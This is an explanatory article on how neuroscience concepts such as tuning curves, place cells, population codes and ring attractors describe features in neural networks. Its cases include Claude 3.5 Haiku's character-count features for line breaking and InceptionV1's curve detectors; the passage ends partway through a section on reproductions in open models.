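# Neuroscience terms for neural network features: place cells, ring attractors and tuning curves

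## What tuning curves, place cells, population codes and ring attractors are

Neuroscientists have a few terms for nerve cells whose activity depends on a continuous quantity, such as the direction an animal faces or its distance from a wall. Researchers who look inside artificial neural networks have borrowed some of these terms, because some of what they find there also responds to a continuous quantity and is hard to describe in ordinary words.

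In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. They found one internal feature that is active when the current line holds about 35 to 55 characters, and another that is active from about 45 to 65. These ranges overlap, and they are approximate because each feature's activity rises and falls smoothly. Researchers usually name features after everyday concepts, but no everyday word means "somewhere around 45 characters into a line". Gurnee and colleagues compare such features to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular part of its surroundings, though they grant that "the analogies are not perfect". Using some of these neuroscience terms implies far more about a network than using others.

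### Inside a language model

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a transformer, the network design behind most current language models. It receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token arrives as an integer, and nothing in the input indicates how many characters the token has. For each token position, the network holds a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Each layer in turn computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

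Much of the computation at a position uses only that position's vector, but attention heads also use information from earlier positions. An attention head compares the current position's vector with those at earlier positions, weights each earlier position by how well it matches, and adds a weighted mixture of information from them to the current position. For instance, a head can put nearly all its weight on the last line break. Information that depends on earlier text, such as the number of characters since that break, can reach the current position only through attention heads.

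A feature is a direction in the space of these vectors, with a strength on each input, that researchers treat as one unit of meaning. On this picture the residual stream at any moment is roughly a sum: so much of one direction, so much of another. Nobody designs the directions, so researchers have to find them, often with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second and much simpler network that learns to rewrite each vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, write its training problem as

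minimise ‖x − zD‖² + λR(z), with z = ReLU(xW).

Here x is the vector from the model, and each row of the dictionary D is a direction of length 1. The autoencoder computes the strengths z by multiplying x by a learned matrix W and setting negative results to zero. The squared term penalises poor reconstruction, R(z) penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between the two. Gurnee and colleagues used a crosscoder, a variant of this tool, with a dictionary of 10 million features.

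To build a probe, a researcher picks a quantity in advance, such as the character count, and fits a simple classifier or regression that predicts it from the activations. A good fit shows that the activations contain the information, but not what shape it takes. Gurnee and colleagues predicted the character count well with a linear regression, yet found that the model's representations of the counts do not lie along a straight line.

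They averaged the residual stream over all tokens at each character count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages trace a curve on which each count has its own position. Such a curve is a feature manifold, meaning a curve or surface in activation space along which a continuous quantity varies. Bhalla and colleagues describe the word "manifold" as partly convention and partly hope, because it is still unknown whether real activations satisfy the strict geometric definition. The feature active at 35 to 55 characters covers one stretch of the curve.

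### Tuning curves and receptive fields

A tuning curve, as Butts and Goldman (2006), in *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding*, define it, is a plot of a neuron's average firing rate against some property of the stimulus. Experimenters present each value of the property repeatedly, average the responses and draw the result. The procedure carries over to network features with activation strength in place of firing rate. Many tuning curves have the shape of a bump, for which a common formula is

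f(x) = A exp(−(x − μ)² / 2σ²).

The response peaks at A when the stimulus x equals the preferred value μ, and σ sets the width of the bump. The unit's receptive field is the range of values or inputs to which it responds. In the study of vision, where the term has a long history, it means the limited part of the visual world that one neuron's activity represents (Solla, 2006, *How Do Neurons Look at the World?*).

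Butts and Goldman show that a neuron only sometimes stands for the value at the peak of its tuning curve. For example, the response of an imaginary unit with μ = 45 characters and σ = 5 falls by 2% of the maximum between 45 and 46 characters, but by 12% between 50 and 51. The unit is therefore most useful for telling neighbouring counts apart on the slope, where its response is well below its peak.

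Which stimuli a neuron best identifies depends on how noisy its responses are. Butts and Goldman calculated how much a neuron's response to a given stimulus reduces uncertainty about which stimulus it was. For a typical bump-shaped curve with little noise, the best-identified stimuli were 37 degrees to either side of the peak. With four times the noise, they were at the peak, because only very strong responses still stood out from the background. Butts and Goldman found the same shift with tuning curves measured in neurons from the visual cortex and from the cricket. A label such as "35 to 55 characters" can therefore give a feature's range correctly but still mislead readers about where in that range the feature is most informative.

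### Population codes

The response of a single unit with a bump-shaped tuning curve is ambiguous. A response at half the maximum fits two values, one on each side of the peak, and many more if the overall strength of the signal can vary. Several units with overlapping tuning curves can together resolve the ambiguity. A representation in which many units jointly encode a value is called a population code.

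Keemink and van Rossum (2025), in *Biases in neural population codes with a few active neurons*, take the cricket as a small example. Four of its neurons encode the direction of the wind, with preferred directions 90 degrees apart. Keemink and van Rossum model each tuning curve as a cosine cut off at a threshold,

f(θ) = A/(1 − c) · [cos(θ − φ) − c]₊,

where θ is the wind direction, φ the neuron's preferred direction, A the peak response and c the threshold. The bracket with the plus sign becomes zero whenever its content is negative. With c = −1 and A = 2 the formula reduces to 1 + cos(θ − φ), which is easy to work by hand.

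If the four units prefer 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees and the wind comes from 30 degrees, their responses are about 1.866, 1.5, 0.134 and 0.5. We can decode the wind direction by adding four arrows, one for each unit, that point in the units' preferred directions and are as long as their responses. The arrows at 0 and 180 degrees add up to 1.866 − 0.134 = 1.732 along the 0-degree axis, and those at 90 and 270 degrees add up to 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 along the 90-degree axis. The combined arrow points at 30 degrees, since the tangent of 30 degrees is about 1/1.732.

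No unit in the set has a preferred direction of 30 degrees, and picking the most active unit would have given 0. The sum gives the right answer for any wind direction θ because the constant parts of opposing responses cancel. The responses along the 0-degree axis, 1 + cos θ and 1 − cos θ, differ by 2 cos θ, and those along the other axis differ by 2 sin θ. If every response doubles, the summed arrow becomes twice as long but its direction doesn't change, so the code keeps the value separate from the strength of the signal.

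All this relies on overlap between the units' tuning curves. If the threshold c is raised to 0.5, each unit responds only within 60 degrees of its preferred direction. A wind from 30 degrees on either side of 0 then drives only the unit that prefers 0, so the activity is the same in both cases and the arrow points at 0. Keemink and van Rossum point out that no reasonable decoder can avoid this error, because where a single neuron is active, the estimates average out at that neuron's preferred direction. In their simulations, such systematic errors shrank as they added neurons but did not fully disappear.

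The method of adding arrows, known as the population vector, became prominent through research on movement. Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues trained monkeys to move a handle from a central light to one of eight lights around it, and recorded from single cells in the motor cortex. Tsytsarev, Volnova and colleagues (2025) describe the results in *Vectorial principles of sensorimotor decoding*. About 75% of the cells active during the movements fired most strongly for a preferred direction, and less the further the movement was from that direction. The weighted sum of the cells' preferred directions predicted the direction in which the arm moved.

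For a quantity that does not wrap around, the counterpart is the average of the units' preferred values, weighted by their activity. If two features centred on 45 and 55 characters were equally active and all others were inactive, this would give a count of 50. This arithmetic does not show whether a language model does anything equivalent.

### Place, boundary and grid cells

John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported the first place cells in 1971, in the rat hippocampus, a brain region important for memory and navigation. Each cell tends to fire only when the rat's head is within one restricted area, called the cell's place field. *Is there a pilot in the brain?* adds that the cell does so whichever way the rat is facing. Different cells have different fields, so the cells active at any moment together indicate where the rat is.

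Researchers predicted boundary cells before finding them. O'Keefe and Neil Burgess recorded place cells in four rectangular boxes of different shapes and found that the firing fields looked like sums of bumps, each at a set distance from a wall. *Oscillations and Boundaries in My Route Through the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* (Burgess, 2025) describes how Burgess and his colleagues then built a model in which place cells receive input from "boundary vector cells", neurons that respond when a boundary lies at a particular distance and compass direction from the animal. Colin Lever later found such neurons in the subiculum, a region next to the hippocampus.

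May-Britt and Edvard Moser's laboratory discovered grid cells in 2005. A grid cell fires at many places, which form a triangular lattice across the whole floor. Burgess calls the discovery proof that the brain generates structure internally. The Mosers shared the 2014 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine with O'Keefe.

### Ring attractors

A ring attractor is a model of a circuit, originally applied to head direction cells. Each of these neurons fires when the animal's head points in one particular direction, wherever in the room the animal stands. James Ranck discovered them in rats in 1984. They keep their tuning for some time in complete darkness, although it gradually drifts, so the current view of the room cannot be the only thing driving them.

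Skaggs, Knierim and colleagues proposed an explanation in *A Model of the Neural Basis of the Rat's Sense of Direction*. In their model, the cells are arranged in a circle by preferred direction (the circle describes their connections, and they need not form a ring in the brain). Neighbours excite each other strongly and distant cells inhibit each other. The only stable state is then a single cluster of active cells, called a bump, which can be anywhere on the circle. When the animal turns right, signals from its balance organs add excitation on the right-hand side of the bump, and the bump moves that way, faster for faster turns. If these signals have the correct strength, the bump moves around the circle at the same rate as the animal turns and so works as a compass.

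Such a circuit is a ring attractor. *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* (Khona and Fiete, 2021) defines an attractor as a minimal set of states to which all nearby states eventually flow. Here the set is a ring of possible bump positions. The connections return activity to the ring if something pushes it off, but activity pushed along the ring stays in its new position, apart from slow drift. Both properties depend on recurrent connections, which feed the cells' output back to them as input.

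### Response, coding and mechanism

Claims that use these terms can have three strengths. A response claim is about how a unit's activity varies with some variable. A coding claim is about how units jointly encode that variable for later use. A mechanism claim is about what produces, sustains and updates the activity.

A tuning curve describes only how a neuron's average response varies with a chosen variable. Many internal computations contribute to that response, and *Unsupervised approach to decomposing neural tuning variability* lists factors besides the chosen variable that can alter it, including the contrast of the stimulus, what came before it and the animal's own movement. A cosine-shaped curve would look the same whether a sense organ drove the neuron directly or a loop of other neurons did.

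Calling a group of neurons a "population code" also implies that the animal uses their combined activity. The worked example shows only that an observer could recover the wind direction by adding up the arrows. Showing that an animal uses the code takes an experiment, such as one done on leeches. A leech bends its body away from a touch on its skin. Each segment has four pressure-sensitive neurons with cosine-shaped tuning curves, spaced evenly around the body. Tsytsarev and colleagues report that William Kristan and his coworkers could estimate the place of the touch from these four neurons with an error of 3% of the circumference, while the leech's own bend was accurate to 8%. The neurons therefore carried enough information to guide the movement.

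This evidence was also compatible with other schemes, such as one in which the most active neuron alone sets the direction. So the experimenters stimulated two of the neurons at once, and the leech bent in the direction the vector sum predicts. They also measured the connections from the pressure neurons to 17 interneurons, the cells at the next stage. The strength of each connection was proportional to the cosine of the difference between the two cells' preferred locations, as a circuit that computes the sum would need. The corresponding test in a language model is to alter the activations that supposedly carry a quantity and check whether the output changes to match the new value.

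Calling a network a ring attractor is a claim about its mechanism, which tuning curves cannot establish. A ring attractor would produce a population with evenly spaced preferred directions. But Khona and Fiete stress that an ordinary feedforward network, in which signals pass from input to output without loops, can also confine activity to a few dimensions and quickly erase disturbances. Decisive evidence must show that the activity pattern persists when the guiding input is absent.

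"Place cell" is harder to classify. Its definition contains only a response claim, that the cell fires when the animal is in one part of its surroundings, but many readers who know the term will also think of a cognitive map. This is an internal representation of space that the animal consults and can maintain without constant input. Place cells became the best-known evidence for such a map through results like one from O'Keefe and Andrew Speakman, who removed the cues that rats had been using to orient themselves in a maze. According to Burgess, the place fields persisted and agreed with the arm of the maze that the rat then chose as its goal.

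Neuroscientists have faced this problem when naming their own findings. In 2008, while Burgess was visiting the Moser laboratory, Trygve Solstad was recording neurons there that fired near walls. Burgess suggested inserting a barrier into the box, and the firing field doubled, as the theory of boundary vector cells predicts. Edvard Moser still chose the name "border cell", because a theory could turn out to be wrong, whereas the data would stand. A researcher who calls a language-model feature a place cell takes the risk Moser avoided, because the name implies a theory of navigation and the evidence may be only a tuning curve.

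## Tuning curves for curve-detecting neurons in a vision model

InceptionV1 is an image classifier from 2014 that assigns each photograph to a category, such as a breed of dog. Like other convolutional networks, it applies the same set of neurons at every position in the image, and each layer takes its input from the layer before. Starting in 2018, Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, and his collaborators tried to work out what individual neurons in its early layers do. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the first article in their series, argued that studying the connections between neurons reveals meaningful algorithms in a network's weights, which are the strengths of those connections.

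The most detailed study in the series is *Curve Detectors*, for which Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) spent months examining ten neurons in InceptionV1's mixed3b layer. These neurons respond to curved lines and edges, although the model's training rewarded only choosing the correct category.

The researchers acknowledged taking their methods from the study of animal vision. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) mentions that neuroscientists had already found curve-sensitive cells in the visual cortex. They found these cells by showing animals drawn shapes. Others had applied such methods to image classifiers. *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* examines single units for the kind of shape tuning found in V4, an area of the visual cortex.

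### Measuring the tuning curves

Each of the ten neurons responds most to curves in one orientation, such as those that bulge towards the upper left. To measure this, Cammarata and colleagues rotated photographs that excited the neurons and plotted all the responses together. Each neuron's tuning curve is roughly Gaussian and centred on its preferred orientation. As one neuron's response falls, a neighbour's rises, and together the tuning curves cover the full circle of orientations.

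Photographs are easy to rotate, but it is hard to change only the radius of a curve in one. So the researchers also drew their own curves, varied orientation and radius independently, and recorded each neuron's response to every combination. The most effective drawings raised a neuron's activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average on ordinary images. These drawings had much the same orientation and curvature as images optimised to maximise the neuron's activity.

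The width of the tuning depended on the radius, with tight curves exciting a neuron over a wider range of orientations than gentle ones did. This is because a full circle contains curves of every orientation and a straight line contains none, so a tighter curve contains more of them. Colour and brightness made little difference.

The neurons also responded partially to straight edges within a narrow band of orientations, so they might have been responding to any shape at the right angle, with no special preference for curves. To test this, the researchers drew angles made of two straight lines. A neuron responded when either line matched the tangent of its preferred curve, and most strongly when both did. When the researchers rounded off the corner in steps, the maximum response rose each time.

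In the drawings, some barely visible changes in orientation or radius moved the activation by several standard deviations. Averaging a tuning curve over many images smooths out these jumps, which makes the neurons look more reliable than they are.

Clear curves are rare in photographs, which makes the neurons' typical behaviour harder to judge. Neuron 379, the most closely studied, is active in 11% of cases, and usually only weakly. Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and images with no curve. Nearly all the images that activated the neuron strongly showed curves. But strong activations are so rare that most of the images he had labelled as curves produced weak activity or none, once the sample was weighted to match the full set of images.

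The researchers then weighted each level of activation by its size as well as its frequency, to estimate how much it contributes to the neuron's average output. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the output. The researchers attributed the rest to labelling mistakes and noisy images. They found some support for this when they traced the activity back through the network, which revealed faint curves in many images that Cammarata had labelled as having none. Still, the result is much less clear-cut than the one from the drawings.

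### What tuning curves add to the label

The tuning curves of the ten curve detectors show which orientations each neuron responds to and how these ranges overlap. Neuron 379, for example, is close to its threshold for curves about 45 degrees from its preferred orientation, and curves further away inhibit it. If ten neurons with tuning curves this wide were evenly spaced, their preferred orientations would be 36 degrees apart and most curves would excite two or three neurons, which is the kind of overlap a population code needs.

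When Cammarata and colleagues plotted the tuning curves around a circle, they found uneven spacing, with two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. A list of ten neurons with the same label could not have shown this. The label also would not distinguish these neurons from the curve detectors in the two layers studied before mixed3b. Many of those earlier detectors have a second, weaker bump 180 degrees from the first, which the researchers call an echo, while the mixed3b detectors have no echoes.

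Some other neurons in the layer were already known to respond to curves in two very different orientations, and these help to fill the gaps. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) used sparse autoencoders to look for what else detects curves in the missing orientations. She tested the features she found on the same kind of drawn curves. Some closely matched the known neurons, while others responded most strongly to orientations in the gaps.

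One of the double-curve neurons split mainly into three features, two for single curves and one for the double curve. Gorton suspected that the double-curve feature was a failure of the autoencoder, so she trained two more autoencoders with a higher penalty on activity. The double-curve feature became weaker and the single-curve features became stronger, which is consistent with her suspicion. The gaps therefore seem to exist only among individual neurons. The layer represents the missing orientations with combinations of neurons.

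### From separate detectors to a ring

If there are features for more and more orientations, that would suggest a continuous ring in activation space, with each feature covering one arc. In *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, Gorton (2024) writes that there is evidence that curve-detector features form a manifold. She gives this one sentence and cites her own social media post, so the claim has much less published support than her results on the gaps.

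The main experiment in that paper bears on what shape such a manifold could have. Gorton trained a crosscoder on InceptionV1's responses to 32 versions of each image (16 rotations and their mirror images). She then compared the parts of each feature that correspond to different rotations. A feature for straight lines matched itself after a rotation of 180 degrees, whereas curve features did so only after a full 360. If the curve features do lie on a ring, going around it once corresponds to one full rotation of the image.

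The number of features that cover the ring may depend on the autoencoder. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained autoencoders with 4, 8 or 24 features on artificial data that lay exactly on a circle. Autoencoders with more features divided the circle into shorter arcs because this slightly reduced the training loss, even though the data contained no natural units of these sizes.

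Michaud and colleagues also trained an autoencoder with 7,680 features on mixed3b, and a meaningful fraction of these features had a near-identical neighbour. Such neighbours could be finely tiling a ring or could simply be duplicates, and the measurement doesn't distinguish the two. The width of a sparse feature's tuning curve can therefore partly reflect the size of the dictionary. This doesn't apply to the ten original neurons, because they are components of InceptionV1 itself. Dictionary size also doesn't seem to affect the character-count features that Gurnee and colleagues liken to both curve detectors and place cells, because dictionaries of different sizes produced features with very similar receptive fields. The effect is still worth checking for in other sparse features of language models, whose responses Bhalla and colleagues liken to tuning curves.

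### Reading the weights and rebuilding the circuit

None of these measurements shows how InceptionV1 computes the responses. For that, the researchers turned to the weights. Before negative values are set to zero, a neuron's activation is

b + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ,

where a₁ to aₙ are the activations of neurons in the previous layer, w₁ to wₙ are the weights of the connections from them, and b is a constant. Each product is exactly what one earlier neuron contributes. Cammarata and colleagues used these products to find the faint curves in their photographs.

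The tuning measurements helped explain the mechanism behind the curve neurons. The weights were hard to interpret on their own, but once the researchers knew which shapes the earlier neurons preferred, they could read the weights as instructions for combining those shapes. They found that the curve neurons are built in stages from simpler neurons for edges and lines, with the curve detectors in the layer just before mixed3b as an intermediate step.

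Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested this account in *Curve Circuits* by building their own curve detector. Olah wrote a small program that set the weights for hundreds of neurons across five layers, following the algorithm the team had worked out rather than copying the trained values. On drawn curves, the hand-built neurons responded much like the trained ones across a range of radii and orientations, but they were not robust to colour and texture. The account therefore explains how the network detects the shape of a curve better than how the neurons detect curves in real photographs.

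The rebuilt circuit also shows that the curve detectors do not form a ring attractor, which the tuning curves alone could not rule out. Their ten overlapping bumps around a circle look much like the tuning of head direction cells, which researchers explain with a ring attractor. But signals in InceptionV1 only pass forward, so no connections feed a bump of activity back to itself, and nothing would sustain it if the image were blank.

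### Tuned transistors

The standard objection to relying on tuning curves comes from an experiment on a computer chip. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied the MOS 6502, the processor used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an early Atari games console. Engineers know exactly how the chip works, so researchers can check any conclusion about it. Another team had photographed it under a microscope and reconstructed all 3,510 transistors and their connections, which made it possible to simulate the chip starting up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

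Jonas and Kording treated a transistor switching from off to on like a neuron firing. They plotted how often each transistor switched against the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel. A small number were strongly tuned to brightness, some with a single clean peak. None of the five examples they present has anything directly to do with the pixel's brightness. Their best guess is that the tuning reflects differences between stages of a game, which affect both the picture and the workings of the chip.

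They argue that the same could happen in a brain. A neuron's tuning curve can look the same whether the neuron computes a quantity, supplies something to the computation or only receives the result.

Jonas and Kording also analyzed the transistors as a population, reducing their activity to six underlying signals. Some of these closely followed the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. So the population encoded variables important to the chip's operation, but finding them revealed little about how the chip processes information.

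Interventions could mislead as well. Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any of another 1,560 kept all the games from starting. The remaining 385 each stopped only one or two of the games. Some of these perform simple operations, such as addition, that Donkey Kong happened to need, so it would be misleading to call them "Donkey Kong transistors".

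Researchers could have made the same kind of mistake with the curve neurons. Clocks appear in many of the photographs that most strongly excite neuron 379, so a researcher who looked only at photographs might have called it a clock detector. One neuron in the layer after mixed3b has a tuning curve like that of an upward-facing curve detector, but with puzzling extra responses at two other angles. The images that excite it show that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle.

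But this objection has a good answer for the ten neurons in mixed3b. Jonas and Kording recorded brightness while the games ran, so it varied with everything else the chip was doing. Cammarata and colleagues could change a curve's orientation while keeping the rest of the drawing the same, which rules out clocks and similar coincidences as explanations for the tuning. This control doesn't reveal the mechanism, but researchers can read it from the weights, and the hand-built circuit confirmed that it produces the observed tuning.

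Jonas and Kording mention a demanding standard under which we understand part of a system once we can replace it with a synthetic component. The hand-built curve detector comes fairly close to meeting this standard for drawn curves but falls short for photographs.

There is less evidence about how the rest of InceptionV1 uses the curve neurons. The weights show that the network builds circle detectors from curve detectors of different orientations, so later neurons use curves as parts of larger shapes. This evidence is weaker than that from the leech, where stimulating the neurons changed the movement. The corresponding experiment would set the curve neurons to a pattern that represents a different orientation and check whether later layers respond as if the curve in the image had rotated.

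## Character-count features described as place cells

The curve neurons in InceptionV1 respond to shapes that are present in the image. A language model can't read the length of a line directly from its input, which contains neither a character count nor a picture of the page. But source code, email archives and court rulings often have a maximum line width, so a model that learns to predict such text has to predict where the lines break, which even very small models can do.

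To break a line correctly, a model needs the number of characters in the line so far, the maximum width and the length of the next word. The model has to infer the width from earlier lines. To study this, Gurnee and colleagues took varied prose, removed its line breaks and inserted new ones at the last word boundary that fitted a fixed width. They used widths from 15 to 150 characters, in steps of 5. By the third line of a passage, Claude 3.5 Haiku predicted the breaks with high probability at every width.

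Many of the experiments use one prompt with lines up to 50 characters wide. It stops after the word "called", 42 characters into a line. The next word, "aluminum", would take ten characters with its space and full stop, but only eight remain, so the correct prediction is a line break.

### Ten features along a curve

Gurnee and colleagues first noticed the features for 35 to 55 and 45 to 65 characters because both were active on the word "called". To find others, they measured how every feature in their dictionary was tuned to the character count. Ten features had smooth tuning curves that varied strongly with the count. Their ranges overlap, so two are active for most character counts.

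These ten features capture most of what the model represents about the count. When the researchers rebuilt the residual stream from the ten features alone and averaged the result at each count, the resulting curve was close to the original. It had slight kinks near the feature directions, as happens when a few joined pieces approximate a smooth curve.

The linear regression mentioned earlier accounted for 98.5% of the variation in the true count after the model's second layer (R² = 0.985). This is compatible with a curved representation, just as height alone is enough to identify a step on a spiral staircase. Seen in three dimensions, the average vectors for the 150 counts resemble a helix. Using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most, Gurnee and colleagues showed that six directions accounted for 95% of the variance.

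Using six dimensions for a single number lets the model place the counts along a winding curve, where points can be well separated while their vectors have similar lengths. If the counts lay at equal steps along one straight ray, the vector for 150 would have to be far longer than the vector for 1, or neighbouring counts would be too close together to tell apart through the noise. Transformers also rescale their vectors between steps, which removes much of the information that length could carry. The curve lets attention heads detect the end of a line, too, by rotating the curve for the count against a similar curve for the line width.

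The count is still only approximate. Classifiers that Gurnee and colleagues trained to pick the exact count out of 150 possibilities had a typical error of 5 characters. This precision is consistent with features whose ranges are 20 characters wide.

### Changing the count

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the curve seen in the activations affects the model's predictions by deleting the directions that hold it from the residual stream in one early layer. The model's prediction error rose substantially only where the next token was a line break. For comparison, they deleted the same number of random directions.

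Deleting directions can have side effects, because other features may share them. Gurnee and colleagues consider this less of a worry here, since the count is active on nearly every token and so leaves little room for sharing. They also ran a more precise experiment, in which they changed the count in the aluminum prompt from 42 to other values. For each new count c, they replaced the activation a with

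a − μ₄₂ + μ_c,

where μ₄₂ and μ_c are the average activations at 42 and at c characters. They did this in three neighbouring early layers, at the last two tokens, and kept the two counts consistent with each other. The change altered whether the model predicted a line break, even when they confined it to the six dimensions of the curve.

The leech experiments passed this kind of test, and here it supports the coding claim that later parts of the model use the count carried by these dimensions. The substitution was tested on only one prompt, but the deletion was tested on the wider set of texts. Both experiments altered the space that contains the curve, so they do not show whether the model uses anything like the ten separate features to read the count. The features may only be a convenient way for researchers to describe positions along the curve.

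### The claim about place cells, and dilation

Gurnee and colleagues call the features "quite analogous" to curve detectors and place cells, because in all three cases a set of units, each active over its own range of values, represents a continuous variable. Their closest comparison is with "place cells on a 1-D track", such as those of a rat running along a narrow runway. They grant that the analogies are imperfect but still expect "fruitful conceptual overlap" between neuroscience and the study of neural networks. They base the comparison on how the features respond and what they jointly represent, and don't claim that the brain and the model compute position in the same way.

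Gurnee and colleagues also point to dilation, the widening of the features' ranges as the count grows, and compare it to the way animals perceive number. The widening appears across the ten features as a whole, but it is hard to see in the features for 35 to 55 and 45 to 65 characters, whose ranges are about equally wide.

Nieder (2020), in *Absolute Numerosity Discrimination as a Case Study in Comparative Vertebrate Intelligence*, describes the behaviour in detail. A monkey or crow sees a display of dots, waits briefly, and must respond if the next display has the same number. The animals most often confuse neighbouring numbers, and they confuse large numbers over a wider range than small ones. The pattern follows Weber's law,

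ΔI / I = c,

where I is a quantity, ΔI is the smallest difference from it that the animal can reliably detect, and c is a constant. If c is 0.5, an animal that can just tell 10 dots from 15 needs 30 dots to notice a difference from 20. For displays of 4 to 30 dots, macaques and humans who had no time to count had the same average value of c, 0.55.

Nieder reports the same pattern in single neurons in humans, monkeys and crows. Each of these neurons responds most to a preferred number of dots, and neurons that prefer larger numbers have broader tuning curves. *Topographic numerosity maps cover subitizing and estimation ranges* reports that tuning width increased with preferred number in every number map of every human participant.

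Weber's law is stronger than dilation because it requires the widths to grow in proportion to the number. If a feature centred on 45 characters is 20 characters wide, one centred on 120 should be about 53 wide. Gurnee and colleagues describe the widening as slow and don't claim it is proportional.

The causes may also differ. Monkeys seem to take in all the dots at once, since their reaction times stay about the same for larger displays. A language model has to add up the lengths of tokens. If its errors on individual tokens are independent, the total error grows with the square root of the number of tokens, so four times as many tokens would only double it. This would produce dilation, but more slowly than Weber's law requires. Other explanations are possible, and none of these studies tested this one. The parallel is with neurons tuned to number, so it adds little to the comparison with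 place cells.

### How attention heads build the count

Gurnee and colleagues estimate that attention heads affect the character count four times as much as the small feedforward networks that make up the rest of each layer. They leave those networks out of their explanation of how the model counts.

They introduce the method with an idealised counter that has one head. At the start of a line, the head puts all its attention on the last line break. Each new token then takes a fixed share α of the attention away from the break. The break contributes nothing to the head's output, and each token contributes an amount proportional to its length. The output is therefore

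α × (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓⱼ),

where ℓ₁ to ℓⱼ are the lengths of the j tokens since the break. This is the character count multiplied by a constant. The counter runs out of attention after 1/α tokens, so it needs a small α or the help of other heads on long lines.

For example, when the Gettysburg Address is wrapped at 40 characters, its second line is "fathers brought forth on this continent,". Suppose each word forms one token with the space before it, and the comma is a separate token. The last column shows a cruder estimate, the number of tokens multiplied by an average length of 4.5 characters.

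| Token | Characters | True count | Tokens × 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| fathers | 7 | 7 | 4.5 |
| brought | 8 | 15 | 9 |
| forth | 6 | 21 | 13.5 |
| on | 3 | 24 | 18 |
| this | 5 | 29 | 22.5 |
| continent | 10 | 39 | 27 |
| , | 1 | 40 | 31.5 |

With α = 0.1, the idealised counter has 30% of its attention left on the line break at the comma and outputs 0.1 × 40 = 4, which is correct after scaling. The crude estimate is 8.5 characters too low because the tokens in this line are longer than average.

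The real heads start from something like the crude estimate and then correct it. L0H1, a head in the first layer, attends to the line break for roughly the first four tokens of a line. While it does, it adds to the directions for counts of 5 to 20 and subtracts from those for 30 to 80, because so few tokens are unlikely to contain 30 or more characters. Its attention then spreads over the most recent four to eight tokens. Once the head no longer attends to the break, the line must contain about eight tokens, and the head's default output corresponds to a count of 40.

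The correction depends on the length of the tokens the head attends to. If they are shorter than 4 characters, the head favours counts of 10 to 35 over counts above 40, and if they have 5 or more characters, it does the opposite. When the head attends to both the break and the tokens, its output is a blend of the two cases.

At "forth", the third token of the example, L0H1 would still be attending to the break and would indicate 5 to 20 characters, slightly below the true 21. If its attention to the break falls evenly to zero between the fourth token and the eighth, a quarter of it is still on the break at the comma. Giving that weight to 12, near the middle of the low range, and the rest to 40 yields 0.25 × 12 + 0.75 × 40 = 33. The tokens average 5.7 characters, so the correction would raise this towards the true count of 40. At 40 characters, the features for 35 to 55 and for about 20 to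 45 should both be active.

On longer lines, this head is of little use by itself because it no longer attends to the line break. Apart from the correction, its output is the same at 60 characters as at 120. Other heads attend to the break for different numbers of tokens, so each is informative over a different part of the line. In the first layer, each head's output lies nearly along a straight ray, and the curve appears only when the outputs are added.

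Five important heads in the first layer estimate the character count with an R² of 0.93. Adding six heads from the second layer raises the R² to 0.97. The second-layer heads work in much the same way but can also use the first layer's estimates, which makes the count more accurate.

The evidence for this account is the heads' weights, their attention patterns and the accuracy of their combined output. The curve detectors passed a more demanding test than this, because Gurnee and colleagues did not set a new network's weights by hand and show that it counts.

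### The "@@" illusion

If the counting heads measure from the last line break, then anything else they treat as a starting point should disrupt the count. Gurnee and colleagues looked for such a case in other kinds of text. In git diffs, which are records of changes to computer code, some heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one attended instead to the characters "@@". These characters mark off a header, so it can make sense to start measuring there.

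The researchers then inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the length of the line. The heads divided their attention between the line break and the "@@", and the model no longer predicted a line break. Gurnee and colleagues call this a visual illusion, by analogy with drawings in which arrowheads make a line look longer or shorter than it is, though they don't claim the two have the same cause.

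Any stray characters might confuse a model, so the researchers repeated the test with 180 two-character sequences. Most lowered the probability of a line break only moderately from its original 0.79 and left it as the top prediction. A few had a large effect, and most of these, such as ">>", "}}" and "||", appear in code or separate pieces of text. Many of the sequences with large effects also drew attention away from the line breaks.

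The illusion also works when a prompt explicitly asks which of two pieces of text is shorter. Inserting "@@" can change the model's answer, and the order of the options makes no difference. But if the text after the "@@" is longer than the other option, the model chooses the other option, as it would if it were measuring from the "@@".

These results are good evidence that the heads need a starting point and that researchers can move it. They are weaker evidence for the rest of the algorithm, because a model that counted every character exactly from its starting point would be susceptible to the same illusion.

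### Reproductions in open models

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a closed model, so outside researchers cannot inspect its activations. In 2026, three groups looked for similar representations in models with public weights.

Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and tested how well models predict the line breaks. Gemma-2-9B predicted 77.9% of them correctly, while the four sizes of GPT-2 scored between 12.3% and 19.7%. Size alone doesn't explain the gap, since Pythia-410m reached 63.8% and is much smaller than the largest GPT-2. Sinii and Balagansky suspect that the mix of training data matters more, including how much formatted text it contains.

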